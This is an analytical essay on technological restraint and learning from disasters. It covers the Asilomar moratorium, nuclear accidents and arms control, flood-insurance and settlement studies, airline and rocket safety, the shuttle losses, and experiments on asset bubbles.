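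In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would splice in DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. The moratorium was voluntary, and as far as anyone knows scientists kept to it.

About 150 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments would remain off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into detailed rules for the researchers it funded.

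NIH began relaxing its rules in the late 1970s, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. At a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infectious disease had concluded that nobody was likely to turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ by accident. NIH scientists also tested the original fear directly, by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. This early work did not cause the epidemics people had feared.

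James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but later dismissed the alarm as a mistake. He has a good case that it was a false positive by Hansen and Tickner's standard, because a funding agency restricted the work and later evidence showed with high confidence that most of it was safe. Defenders of Asilomar reply that nobody could have known this in 1974. The moratorium delayed some laboratories by less than a year, although research on tumour viruses was delayed longer. The precautions gave scientists time to test the danger.

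Both sides can be right, because one is judging the hazard and the other the decision. The swine flu programme was defensible in the same way, but vaccination can't be undone, whereas NIH could loosen its rules as the evidence came in.

Asilomar is weaker evidence about restraint in general. The scientists belonged to a small community, many depended on the same few funders, and no company yet had a product to lose. They also had a self-interested reason to act, since legislators might otherwise have imposed stricter rules. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. At the time, the Soviet Union was secretly starting a large programme to develop new ones, partly through genetic engineering, despite having signed the 1972 treaty banning them.

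### Three technologies that societies held back

The research group AI Impacts runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for situations in which an actor could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of the harm to others. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. Geoengineering means deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. In human challenge trials, researchers infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine quickly.

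AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what people gave up:

| Technology | Value forgone | What held it back | Earliest date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments it would need | 1974 |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements | 1964 |
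| Challenge trials for covid-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in total | Ethics boards had little to gain by approving them | 1974 |

These are guesses to the nearest power of ten, and the group's pages give different figures. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws lessons from the three cases, puts the cost of avoiding nuclear power at tens of billions of dollars a year in some countries and mentions only "many thousands" of lives for the challenge trials.

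The essay attributes most of the restraint to social norms backed by regulation. If Pfizer had defied regulators and infected volunteers with covid, it would probably have lost its standing in medicine as well as paying a fine. Disapproval among scientists was enough to discourage geoengineering research, even without a law against it. After one prominent figure broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. Opponents of experiments also argued that nobody had shown the technology to be safe, an objection that was hard to answer without experiments.

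Regulators have their own reason for caution, because people blame them if they approve something that goes badly but rarely notice if they block something that would have gone well. AI Impacts finds it impressive that regulators can hold back a technology worth many billions of dollars. But this uneven blame would lead them to block good technologies as well as bad ones.

AI Impacts' biggest doubt about its own argument is whether the people making the decisions could have collected much of the value. An earlier vaccine would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might have sold about as many doses either way. Replacing coal with nuclear power would make the air cleaner for everyone, but the company that built the reactor couldn't charge people for the cleaner air. If nobody stood to make much money, there was little temptation to resist. AI Impacts isn't sure whether the temptation in these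 cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. Some of the gains would certainly have gone to the decision-makers, since drug companies spend billions of dollars a year on trials.

These cases are evidence that societies can stop a technology, but the optimist also needs evidence that they stop the right ones. A pessimist could cite the same three cases as examples of bad judgement. AI Impacts' author thinks public support for current nuclear safety rules is "gravely mistaken", and if the estimates for challenge trials are even roughly correct, caution about them led to a great many deaths.

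### What people learned from nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained from one of its reactors. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted, but very little radiation escaped.

Almost the same thing had happened eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A similar valve stuck and the operators made the same mistake, but their reactor was running at low power and they noticed in time. This was a near miss, an event that luck or a late correction kept from becoming a disaster. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to send clearer instructions to the operators of its other plants, but they did not reach Three Mile Island before the accident.

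After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry founded an institute to inspect plants and share reports of incidents. The industry had drawn a narrow lesson that fit the accident, and it permanently changed how it operated.

The public drew broader lessons. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 could surge in power as its cooling water boiled away, and it lacked the strong containment building usual in the West. Italy had no reactors of that type, but a referendum there in November 1987 went against nuclear power, and the country soon closed all its plants. In AI Impacts' view, Chernobyl made a strong case for designing reactors responsibly, but much of the public took it as a reason to abolish them.

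Germany did something similar after the Fukushima accident, in which a tsunami flooded the backup generators for the cooling pumps. Within months the government had permanently shut eight reactors and set closing dates for the rest, though no tsunami of that size threatened any of them. The last three closed in April 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and that deaths from air pollution made up most of the cost to society. Japan also shut down its reactors. Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated that higher electricity prices led people there to heat their homes less, and that more people died of the cold as a result than died in the accident.

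The German decision has a serious defence. Chancellor Angela Merkel argued that if a country as technically advanced as Japan could misjudge the risk so badly, Germany might have misjudged its own risks too, even though she did not expect a tsunami there. That is a fair inference, and it should make everyone somewhat less confident in risk estimates. But it applies to every technology that relies on such estimates, and it gives no reason to close reactors before coal plants, which harm people every day in normal operation. On this evidence, Germany and Japan may have made a more harmful mistake than the countries Fressoz criticised for continuing to build.

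The effect of the accidents themselves is harder to judge. AI Impacts calls such events "warning shots", meaning limited incidents that reveal a larger danger while there is still time to act. Opponents of nuclear power still cite them decades later. The accidents may have turned people against the technology, or they may only have given people who already opposed it a useful argument. The American record suggests a bit of both, since building costs there began to climb around 1970, nine years before Three Mile Island. France kept relying on nuclear power after all three accidents.

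### Attempts to control the bomb

Both sides of the debate cite nuclear weapons, which countries first tried and failed to bring under international control in 1946. That June, Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a plan to a new United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and no country could use its veto to escape punishment for cheating. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and inspections worked out later, so each country was asking the other to take the first risk. The commission approved the plan in December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

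Later agreements required less. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that countries don't divert material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while they pursue disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

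In 1963 President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. In 2026 there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union. This outcome is much better than well-informed people expected.

It is uncertain how much the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments that didn't want a bomb had the least reason to refuse to sign. Others relied on American protection or feared American pressure, and some found the weapons too expensive. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined, but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

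IAEA inspectors learned from their failures. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had regularly visited. Their rules had limited them mainly to materials and buildings that Iraq had declared. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a stronger agreement that lets inspectors ask for much more information and visit undeclared places. It is voluntary, but most countries have accepted it.

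### Near misses and Sagan's argument

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small signalling charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The air inside was hot and foul, and the crew had lost contact with Moscow. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, the captain thought war might have started and ordered the torpedo made ready. Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine flotilla, helped to calm him, and the submarine surfaced. Orlov gave this account decades later, and other Soviet veterans have questioned parts of it, so nobody can be sure how close the captain came to firing.

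The second case occurred on 26 September 1983, when tensions were high after the Soviet Union shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month. A Soviet satellite system indicated one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would hardly start a war with five missiles, he knew that the system was new, and ground radar had detected nothing. Investigators later attributed the false warnings to sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov was one of several safeguards against mistaken retaliation, since he had no power to launch anything and his superiors might well have waited for the radar.

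In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, searched American military records for nuclear near misses to test two theories of accidents. According to high reliability theory, an organisation can run a dangerous technology with almost no serious accidents if its leaders put safety first, install backups and learn from small mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued in his normal accident theory of 1984 that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually when a system's parts interact in ways nobody foresees and trouble spreads too fast for anyone to step in. American nuclear forces had strict discipline and plenty of money, so if high reliability theory worked anywhere, it should have worked there. Sagan found a long series of near misses that fitted Perrow's theory better.

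On 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and gave pilots the signal to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. The pilots believed that war had begun, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

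Other incidents began with safety measures. The Air Force kept a bomber with nuclear weapons circling over its radar station at Thule, in Greenland, so that if contact with the station failed, the crew could report whether it still existed. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles away. If it had hit the station or one of its nuclear weapons had gone off, commanders in the United States would have seen much the same signs as in a Soviet attack.

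Sagan also explains why such organisations learn badly. The people who know most about a mistake would often be punished for reporting it. Secrecy keeps other units from hearing about it. When nothing terrible follows, commanders can take the event as proof that the system works. On 28 October 1962 a radar station reported a missile flying towards Florida because operators had been running a test tape that simulated an attack. The same kind of error happened again seventeen years later, in November 1979, when a training programme put a large Soviet attack on the screens of the American warning centre.

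Defenders of the system reply that the safeguards held in each of these cases. The bombs at Thule, and those that fell near Palomares in Spain in 1966, scattered plutonium but did not produce a nuclear explosion, which their designers had meant to prevent. In 1979 officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. The organisations also changed some practices. The Air Force stopped flying routine alert missions with nuclear weapons after Thule, and the warning centre moved its testing to a separate site after 1979. Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link in 1963 because messages had taken hours during the Cuban crisis.

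One way to judge between these views is to ask what kept each event from going further. At Thule it was the design of the bombs, and in 1979 it was a planned cross-check, so both events support the defenders. At Volk Field it was a man in a car, and on B-59 it seems to have been a senior officer who could as easily have sailed on another of the flotilla's submarines. Those two events support Sagan, because nobody had planned the interventions or could count on them the next time. They also make it harder to treat every past warning of nuclear war as a false alarm, as Mueller does, although how much eighty years without such a war can prove is a separate, statistical question.

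### Arms control in 2026

The Cuban crisis and the fear that followed it helped to produce a series of treaties, many of which have since lapsed. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 now. The large reductions made during the late Cold War and afterward have therefore mostly survived, but the agreements that limited the remaining weapons have weakened. The United States left the treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating it. In 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests, which the United States had never ratified.

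New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. It allowed a single extension, used in 2021, and expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. China, whose arsenal is smaller but growing quickly, was never part of it. The NPT and the IAEA's inspections remain, but they were designed to stop new countries from getting the bomb and don't limit how many the existing nuclear powers can build.

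## Statistics on memory and safety after disasters

Governments have kept to the CFC treaty for almost forty years and New START lasted fifteen, but we can't infer how long a lesson usually lasts from a few famous agreements. Measuring that requires a danger that recurs and a record of what many people did before and after each occurrence. Floods suit this well because rivers flood the same valleys repeatedly, and where people build and whether they buy insurance are evidence of how seriously they take the danger.

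### Where Czech settlers built after floods

*How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?* (Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka, 2019) examined seven extreme floods between 1118 and 1845 on the Vltava, the river that runs through Prague. Nearly all were worse than a once-in-a-century flood. The study covered 1,293 towns and villages founded in the 25 years before one of these floods or the 50 years after it, some in the Vltava's basin and the rest elsewhere in what is now the Czech Republic.

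The researchers measured each settlement's safety by its height in metres above the normal water level of the nearest stream or river. They measured from the middle of the settlement's historical centre, using a modern elevation map. They counted 25 years as a generation.

In the first generation after a flood, people founded settlements higher above the water than the previous generation had. In the second generation, the heights of new settlements fell back to about their earlier level, and they changed little over the next two generations. The researchers think people were careful only while eyewitnesses were alive, and they call the idea that communities hand down knowledge of distant disasters a "myth".

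The rise and fall is fairly clear, but this explanation is less certain. The settlements outside the Vltava basin were meant to be a comparison group, but heights rose there too, and by more. The authors reply that many of the same floods struck much of Central Europe, which is plausible but leaves them without a group that the floods missed. Some other nationwide change, such as a change in which land was still empty, could have produced part of the pattern.

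Another, more direct measure was whether a settlement stood inside the area that a once-a-century flood would cover. Only 252 settlements lay in valleys with suitable maps. Overall, the share inside the flood zone did not differ significantly before and after floods, although the two shares followed different trends over the centuries. From the seventeenth century to the nineteenth, people put roughly 10 to 15 percent of new settlements in flood zones even after major floods.

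The founders may have remembered the floods and built near the river anyway. They needed water every day, extreme floods came only once in several generations, and the safer sites were filling up. The heights at which they built show that caution didn't last, but not whether people forgot the danger or decided to accept it.

### Who buys flood insurance, and for how long

American home insurance excludes floods, so households must decide every year whether to buy a separate policy. The federal government sets the prices and doesn't raise them for a town that has just flooded. A change in price therefore can't explain a jump in sales after a flood, so Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, used these sales to study how people's beliefs change.

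He tracked policies per person in 10,841 communities from 1990 to 2007. The number rose by 8 percent in the year of a major flood and peaked the next year at 9 percent above its level before the flood. A town with 100 policies would have had about 109 at the peak. The number then declined, and after nine years he could no longer distinguish it from the old level. When another flood hit the same town, the number rose and fell in the same way.

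Flood insurance sales also rose by about 3 percent in towns that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded community, a third of the increase in the flooded towns. Stations in markets with a major flood broadcast more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations elsewhere. Within a television market, households far from the flood reacted as strongly as those nearby. Households also reacted no more strongly when the flooded area included the county whose flood history was most like their own. Gallagher found no sign that they considered how relevant the flood was to their own risk.

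He explains the rise and fall with a model of Bayesian learning, in which people start with an estimate and adjust it as evidence comes in. If a household remembers every year equally, its estimate of the yearly chance of a flood is:

(floods observed + α) / (years observed + α + β)

The numbers α and β represent the household's initial belief, as if it had already seen α years with a flood and β years without one. To add forgetting, Gallagher multiplies each year's evidence by a discount, δ, once for every year that has passed since. If δ is 1, the household forgets nothing.

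Suppose a town floods every ten years, starting in year 10, and α is 1 and β is 9. By year 49, residents who remember everything have seen four floods, so their estimate is 5/59, or 8.5 percent. The flood in year 50 raises it only to 6/60, or 10 percent.

Suppose δ is 0.8. Last year then counts as 0.8 of a year, the year before as 0.64, and a year a decade ago as about 0.11. The discounted years add up to no more than five however long the record is, so the denominator stays at about 15. In year 49 the four old floods together count as 0.15 of a flood, which gives an estimate of 1.15/15, or 7.7 percent. The new flood counts in full and raises the estimate to 2.12/15, or 14.1 percent.

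| Estimated yearly chance of a flood | Full memory | Forgetting (δ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Year before the flood | 8.5% | 7.7% |
| Year of the flood | 10.0% | 14.1% |
| Five years later | 9.2% | 9.1% |
| Nine years later | 8.7% | 7.7% |

In the model, residents who forget past floods overestimate the danger just after a flood and underestimate it most just before the next one. Gallagher ran the model with and without forgetting on the history of American floods since 1958. With full memory, it could not reproduce both the size of the jump in insurance sales and the speed of the decline. Whenever a version fitted acceptably, the best fit had a δ below 1, which means that residents forget.

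But this doesn't prove that anyone forgot. In an average year about 5.5 percent of a county's residents were new, and newcomers may know only about floods since they arrived. When Gallagher built that into the model, many versions fitted the data without any forgetting. The direct evidence on newcomers is mixed. Sales fell back faster in growing towns, but counties with many newcomers did not differ significantly from those with few. His figures also fit availability bias, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. He had only totals for each community, so he couldn't tell a household that dropped its policy from one that moved away.

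Some households may have been right to drop their policies, since most paid 30 to 40 percent more than the expected damage. But the price and the risk were both steady, so it's hard to see why a household that didn't move should want insurance in one year and not a few years later. Gallagher suggests policies that run for several years or renew automatically, which would keep people insured after the memory faded.

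Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke (2023) found the same pattern over a shorter period in *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households*, which studied places where flood insurance is voluntary. Take-up rose by 7 percent in the year after a flood disaster, and the effect was gone after five years. The effect faded sooner in inland states and was substantially larger if there had also been a flood the year before. Choi and colleagues cite estimates that more than two-thirds of properties exposed to floods have no flood insurance, so a rise of 7 or 9 percent still leaves most of them without it.

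Some policies encourage people to prepare without a recent disaster. *Interpretable Machine Learning Reveals Potential to Overcome Reactive Flood Adaptation* confirms that Americans mostly buy flood insurance after a flood, but finds that they buy more in advance under the Community Rating System, a federal programme that lowers premiums in towns that do more than the minimum to manage floods. According to Gallagher, very few towns take part. People may also be more careful about where they live than neighbourhood figures suggest. *Flood Risk, Insurance, and Housing in the United States*, a working paper from May 2026, finds that net migration into neighbourhoods on floodplains has grown, but that there has been almost none to the individual plots at risk.

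### Airlines

Statistics on commercial flying support the optimistic view much more strongly. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* reports work by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, who compared passenger deaths, including those from deliberate attacks, with the number of passenger boardings.

| Period | Passenger deaths worldwide per 10 million boardings |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 28.6 |
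| 1978–1987 | 13.3 |
| 1988–1997 | 7.7 |
| 1998–2007 | 3.7 |
| 2008–2017 | 1.3 |
| 2018–2022 | 0.7 |

The risk of dying on an airline flight has roughly halved every decade. In the late 1990s the US Federal Aviation Administration set out to cut the fatality rate on US airlines by 80 percent by 2007. Barnett (2015) calculates that the risk per flight in 2007–2015 was 95 percent lower than in 1994–1996.

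The newest figures are less encouraging. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), publishes a measure called fatality risk, which counts a crash that kills half the people on board as half a crash. It rose from 0.03 per million flights in 2023 to 0.06 in 2024 and 0.17 in 2025. IATA attributes more than 77 percent of the 394 deaths in 2025 to two crashes, of an Air India jet and an American regional jet. With only eight fatal accidents in almost 39 million flights, a single bad year is weak evidence of a trend. The longer-term averages may be more informative. The risk averaged 0.12 per million flights in both 2021–2025 and 2016–2025, so by this measure it did not clearly fall over the decade. That could be chance, or the improvement could be slowing.

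Barnett and Reig Torra measured the trend in air safety but did not test what caused it. Barnett suggests that it came from better equipment (such as systems that warn pilots of a collision), extensive training, and the work of regulators and accident investigators. Much of this probably came from studying crashes, but more reliable engines would have made flying safer even if nobody had investigated a crash.

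In 2018–2022, airline passengers in the least safe group of countries died at 36.5 times the rate of those in the safest group. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same types of aircraft, and anyone can read the published accident reports, so access to the lessons of past accidents evidently isn't enough to make flying equally safe. The difference could be due to enforcement, but it could also be due to money, airports or air traffic control.

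### Do rocket makers learn from failure?

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Madsen and Desai concluded that organisations that launch rockets learn from failures, and learn more from them than from successes. According to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business, they analysed more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, they also seemed to retain 89 percent of what they had learned from a failure, compared with 34 percent of what they had learned from a success. If the rate of loss stayed constant, a little over half of the knowledge gained from a failure would remain after five years.

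These percentages come from a model much like Gallagher's, in which older experience counts for less. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) raises a serious objection to this method, showing that it can indicate learning where there is none. Researchers usually predict each outcome from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. In a series of launches, those with the same number of earlier failures form a run of successes that ends with a failure, because that failure starts the next group. Within each group, the failure always comes after the most successes, even if every outcome is random. An analyst will conclude that successes make failure more likely and that each failure brings the risk back down.

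Bennett and Snyder simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes. In that example, each past failure appeared to cut the chance of another by about 3 percentage points. Across many sets of random data, nearly half the results looked statistically significant, when only 5 percent should have.

This false pattern, in which people seem to learn from failure and grow careless with success, is much like the one Madsen and Desai reported. Bennett and Snyder list Madsen and Desai's study among those that used the method, but they did not re-run it, and the study's other controls may have weakened the bias. Bennett and Snyder applied a better test to liver transplants, checking whether a failed operation affected the next few, and found no direct evidence of learning. Strategy Science (2026), which published their paper, has since given it a best-paper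 award. Rocket makers may well learn more from failure, but the figures of 89 and 34 percent are weak evidence for it.

What a rocket maker learns may also stay inside the company. The Space Review reports that the third launch of SpaceX's Falcon 1 failed because residual thrust pushed the first stage into the second just after they separated. Residual thrust had caused similar failures on Atlas and Thor flights about forty years earlier.

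### Challenger and Columbia

NASA lost two space shuttles seventeen years apart. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through the joint. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching in such cold. NASA officials challenged the advice, and the company's managers withdrew it.

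In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that the standard for acceptable O-ring damage had loosened over several years. She rejected the popular view that managers had knowingly broken the rules to stay on schedule. The original design allowed no damage to the O-rings. When engineers found erosion on one after a flight in 1981, they analysed it, decided that the joint still had enough safety margin and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. O-rings from later flights had worse damage, but the engineers compared it with damage they had already accepted, and each safe landing seemed to prove them right. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. It resembles what Sagan found among nuclear commanders, who took each near miss as proof that the system worked.

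The pattern Vaughan describes is easier to see in hindsight. Eleazer points out in *Launch failures* that nobody had data showing that this combination of joint design, cold and high-altitude winds would destroy a shuttle. The engineers did have a warning: the worst leak before the accident had occurred on the coldest launch yet. But they had also seen a leak after a warm launch, which made their case hard to prove in one evening.

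After the Challenger disaster, NASA stopped flying the shuttle for 32 months, redesigned the booster joint that had failed, and created a new safety office. No booster joint failed again. On 1 February 2003, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, and another crew of seven died. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and broken a hole in the heat shield on the left wing.

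The history of the foam was much like that of the O-rings. The original specification required that no debris hit the shuttle, but foam came off on flight after flight, and managers came to see it as a repair problem. A few months before Columbia's last flight, foam from the tank of the shuttle Atlantis damaged one of its boosters. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) notes that NASA did little to follow this up because the mission had succeeded. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers refused. The accident investigation board, which Vaughan assisted, concluded that NASA had never fixed the organisational failings behind the Challenger accident.

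NASA learned how to build a safer joint but did not apply the broader lesson to the next part that had problems. It is less clear whether the shuttle as a whole became safer. NASA lost one shuttle in the first 25 flights and one in the next 88, and two losses are far too few to show a trend. After Columbia, it flew 22 more missions without losing a crew, but even if the risk had stayed at its earlier average of 2 in 113, the chance of 22 safe flights would have been about two in three. The case that NASA relapsed therefore depends on documents about how people made decisions. Psychologists have since run laboratory experiments to look for the same response to near misses.

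### Fewer reactor accidents, but a heavy tail

In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) compiled a list of 174 accidents at nuclear power stations and related sites between 1946 and 2014. They estimated the cost of each in 2013 dollars, including clean-up, evacuation and $6 million per death, and focused on those that cost at least $20 million.

The rate of these accidents per reactor began falling in the 1970s and dropped sharply after Chernobyl in 1986. It then levelled off at 0.002 to 0.003 a year, or about one accident a year worldwide. The median cost of an accident also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards.

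The largest accidents did not become cheaper. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60 percent of the damage from all 174 accidents. Harms are heavy-tailed when a few very large events dominate the total like this. For accidents since 1980, Wheatley and colleagues describe the tail with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an accident costs more than x million dollars is:

(20 / x)^0.55

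By this formula, accidents that cost more than ten times as much are only about three and a half times rarer. Roughly 8 percent of the accidents that cost at least $20 million would cost more than $2 billion. If damage had no upper limit, the formula would have no finite average, so a few more decades of data could change the estimated average cost completely. (What a quiet period can reveal about such a risk is a separate problem.)

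Wheatley and colleagues also argue that the very worst accidents are "dragon kings", outliers too large to fit even the heavy tail. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) reaches the same conclusion with other tests. The evidence is thin. For radiation releases, it comes from 15 events, four of them suspected outliers, and for financial damage, the result is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

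They also estimated a 50 percent chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, but called the uncertainty "tremendous". Better reporting of small accidents after Three Mile Island may explain some of the apparent improvement. Cost is also a poor measure of harm to health, since much of Fukushima's cost came from evacuation and clean-up.

The nuclear industry changed its designs after accidents, though not everywhere. Wheatley and colleagues repeat an industry official's account that a loss of control at an early experimental reactor in Idaho led to a rule that a rise in a reactor's power must tend to limit itself. In the Chernobyl reactor, a rise in power at low levels tended to cause a further rise.

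### Why some fields improved more than others

The fields differ in at least four ways that could affect learning.

| | How often things go wrong | How soon people find out | Who investigates | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floods | Extreme floods in one place can be generations apart | A choice may go untested for decades | Nobody routinely examines household choices | American households mostly choose whether to insure |
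| Airlines | Several fatal accidents a year worldwide | Usually during the flight | Independent agencies in many countries | Regulators can ground aircraft |
| Rocket launches | About 9 percent of launches from 1957 to 2004 | Usually within minutes | Often the organisation that launched the rocket | Vary by country |
| Space shuttle | Two losses in 135 flights | Within minutes or weeks | Outside boards after a loss, but NASA after a near miss | NASA largely policed itself |
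| Reactors | About one costly accident a year, with disasters decades apart | Quickly for faults, slowly for design errors | Regulators and industry bodies | Regulators can close plants |

The data show that flood insurance rises after a flood and then falls, that flying became much safer, and that costly reactor accidents became less frequent. They also show that airlines get far more practice than towns on a river. Airlines have the advantage on nearly all four differences, so a comparison of five fields can't show which one matters most.

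Comparisons within a field are a little more useful. Choi and colleagues found a larger response when floods came in consecutive years, which suggests that frequent events help people learn. But surgeons also get frequent, fast feedback, and Bennett and Snyder found no direct evidence that they learned from failed transplants. The evidence on independent investigation is mostly expert opinion. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* reports IATA's concern that late accident reports will hold back safety, which is reasonable but not a measured effect.

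Binding rules are probably the best explanation for why lessons last, because a pilot has to follow a procedure whether or not she remembers the crash that led to it. Flood insurance fits this explanation because it lapses when households must decide each year whether to renew. But the studies of insurance didn't compare towns where it was voluntary with towns where the law required everyone to keep a policy.

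The studies of deaths per boarding and reactor damage measured outcomes, while those of insurance policies and the height of villages measured precautions. A town can let its insurance lapse without suffering more flood damage, and an industry can keep taking precautions and still have a disaster. Reactor operators regularly deal with small faults, and the record suggests they have learned from them, but this practice may have taught them little about the rare accidents that cause most of the damage.

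## Experiments on learning from experience and from analogies

Data on insurance sales and where people build show what people did after a disaster, but rarely why. Experimenters can study the reasons more directly because they set the risk and control what each participant has experienced. Economists have done this most thoroughly with bubbles, in which traders bid an asset's price far above its value before the price crashes.

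### Traders who know what a share is worth

Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams published the original experiment in 1988. Small groups of people, mostly students, traded shares for real money. In a typical version, each share paid a random dividend averaging 24 cents in each of 15 trading periods and was worthless afterwards. A share was therefore worth $3.60 at the start and 24 cents in the last period, and the researchers told the traders its value before each period. The price should have fallen steadily, but in 14 of 22 markets traders pushed it well above the value of the remaining dividends, and then it crashed.

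At least some traders in bubbles overpay by mistake, though others might do it on purpose, hoping to resell to someone who will pay even more. When Vivian Lei, Charles Noussair and Charles Plott banned resale in a 2001 experiment, bubbles still formed.

Marginal Revolution's *Identifying and Popping Bubbles* (2009), an economist's summary of the research, reports that telling participants about earlier bubbles doesn't help prevent new ones. *Bubbles and Experience* (Dufwenberg, Lindqvist and Moore, 2003) recounts a 1993 experiment in which Ronald King and colleagues let some traders read the 1988 paper first. Bubbles still formed, except in a market that allowed short-selling, which means selling borrowed shares to profit from a fall in price. The traders who read the paper may have understood it and used it to profit from the bubble, since a trader who expects to sell before the crash has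 no reason to stay out.

Experience worked much better. Lei, Noussair and Plott knew of only one reliable way to eliminate bubbles, which was to use traders who had already taken part in at least two sessions with the same type of asset.

Real markets always contain newcomers, so Dufwenberg and colleagues tested markets that mixed experienced and inexperienced traders. They ran ten sessions with undergraduates at Virginia Tech in October 2001. In each market, six people traded a share that paid either 0 or 20 cents, with equal chances, in each of ten periods, so its expected payout with k periods left was 10 × k cents. The same six people traded in three successive markets. Before the fourth, the researchers replaced two of them in half the sessions and four in the other half. The replacements had spent the past hour doing a crossword in another room.

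At a conference in 2002, about thirty people heard the design and guessed what the result would be. All but four expected bubbles in both kinds of mixed market, as the researchers had. The table shows how closely prices followed the share's true value, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Session | Two newcomers: first market | Two newcomers: fourth market | Four newcomers: first market | Four newcomers: fourth market |
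|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.895 | 0.978 |
| 2 | 0.082 | 0.924 | 0.834 | 0.951 |
| 3 | 0.822 | 0.925 | 0.065 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.268 | 0.868 | 0.002 | 0.118 |
| 5 | 0.582 | 0.954 | 0.112 | 0.799 |

Prices fitted better in the fourth market than in the first in eight of the ten sessions, and the newcomers did not detectably worsen the fit compared with the third market. The 2003 working paper concludes that bubbles "do not occur" even when experienced traders are a minority. That seems too strong, since prices fitted very poorly in three of the fourth markets and there were only five sessions of each kind. A poor fit isn't always a bubble, however, and the researchers suspect that some traders in one of these sessions never understood the market. The published version, *Bubbles and Experience* (2005), makes the more careful claim that bubbles are "substantially abated".

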